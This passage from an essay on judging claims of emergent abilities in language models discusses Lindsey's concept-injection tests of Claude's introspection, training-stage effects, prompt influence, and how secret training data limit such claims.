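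His method is called concept injection. To find a pattern for "dust", for example, he recorded the model's internal activity after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activity for other words. In a separate prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, then added the pattern to its activity at one layer while it answered. He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept.

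Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection, although a true false-alarm rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in twenty. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injections did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

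The claim is that Anthropic did not train Claude to detect injected concepts but found that it can sometimes do so. Lindsey writes that concept injection places models in a setting unlike any they face in training. This makes it plausible that Claude's training did not include this task, but a reader needs to know several other things to evaluate the claim.

One question is which stage of training matters. The base models that Lindsey tested often reported thoughts when there were none, and none had an overall score above zero. Pretraining on human accounts of introspection was therefore not enough for this task. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to an internal circuit that the base model lacks. The researchers left out parts of post-training and identified preference training as the critical stage. In preference training, developers show the model pairs of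 answers and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. A full description of A therefore has to include these pairs. If many of them rewarded accurate answers about the model itself, B would be closer to A than the novelty of concept injection suggests.

Readers also need to know the prompt, because Lindsey's explanation of the experiment seems to help models report injected concepts. When he injected a concept and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", two of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of the same ability, includes a prompt with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, which reports that models can do this. Such prompts may bring out an ability that the model would otherwise not use, but they may also encourage particular answers, so researchers should report false alarms separately for each prompt.

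How broadly the researchers describe B also matters. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the internal state it describes. A model that calls itself a transformer is accurate but may only be repeating what it learned in training. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) attributes to Morris and Plunkett the similar concern that an accurate report need not be caused by the state in question. Lindsey also requires that the model not infer its state from what it has already written, and that it represent the state as its own before reporting it. He has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition. "Notices some injected concepts" is therefore a better description of B than "can introspect".

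With B described this narrowly, the claim does well on the first two tests. It would be false if the developers had trained the model on the task. That is a real possibility for other models, since *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) lists a paper on training small models to introspect. Anthropic could check its own training data, and researchers with access to a model's internal activity can repeat the experiment.

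The broader description does not clearly pass the third test. If models could generally report their own states, a model's judgments about whether sentences are grammatical should match the probabilities it gives those sentences better than they match the probabilities other models give. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Binder and colleagues did find that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But they had fine-tuned the first model to predict itself, so its success is not evidence of an untrained ability. The survey describes the results on such privileged access as mixed. A claim whose prediction is partly wrong is still informative, because the error shows where the description of B has to be narrower.

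### Vague grades and secret data

Grades of exposure can be useful even though their boundaries are vague. Two careful people could disagree about whether an invoice counts as a three-digit sum, or whether an essay about doubt counts as a demonstration of introspection. In such cases, researchers can report results with and without the disputed material. If a model adds equally well when the invoices are removed from its training text, it doesn't matter whether they counted as sums. If its accuracy collapses, the researchers have learned that the ability depends on the invoices. Researchers can also describe the closest known material and let readers choose the grade.

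A harder problem is that most commercial training data are secret. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that outsiders can't reliably detect training on a test task, so they adjust for it by giving every model the same practice on the task. They compare training on the test task to training at high altitude, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it afterwards, and other athletes took it up.

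Giving every model the same training on B makes the comparison between them fair, but it can't establish that a particular model had never been trained on B before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can show that different amounts of training on B are enough to explain a difference between two models. Showing this often refutes a claim of emergence, but it can never prove one.

Researchers can support such a claim by using a model with public training data, as Rogers and Luccioni recommend for research in general. A developer can also let outside examiners search its training data for B. Either would cost much less than retraining a large model.
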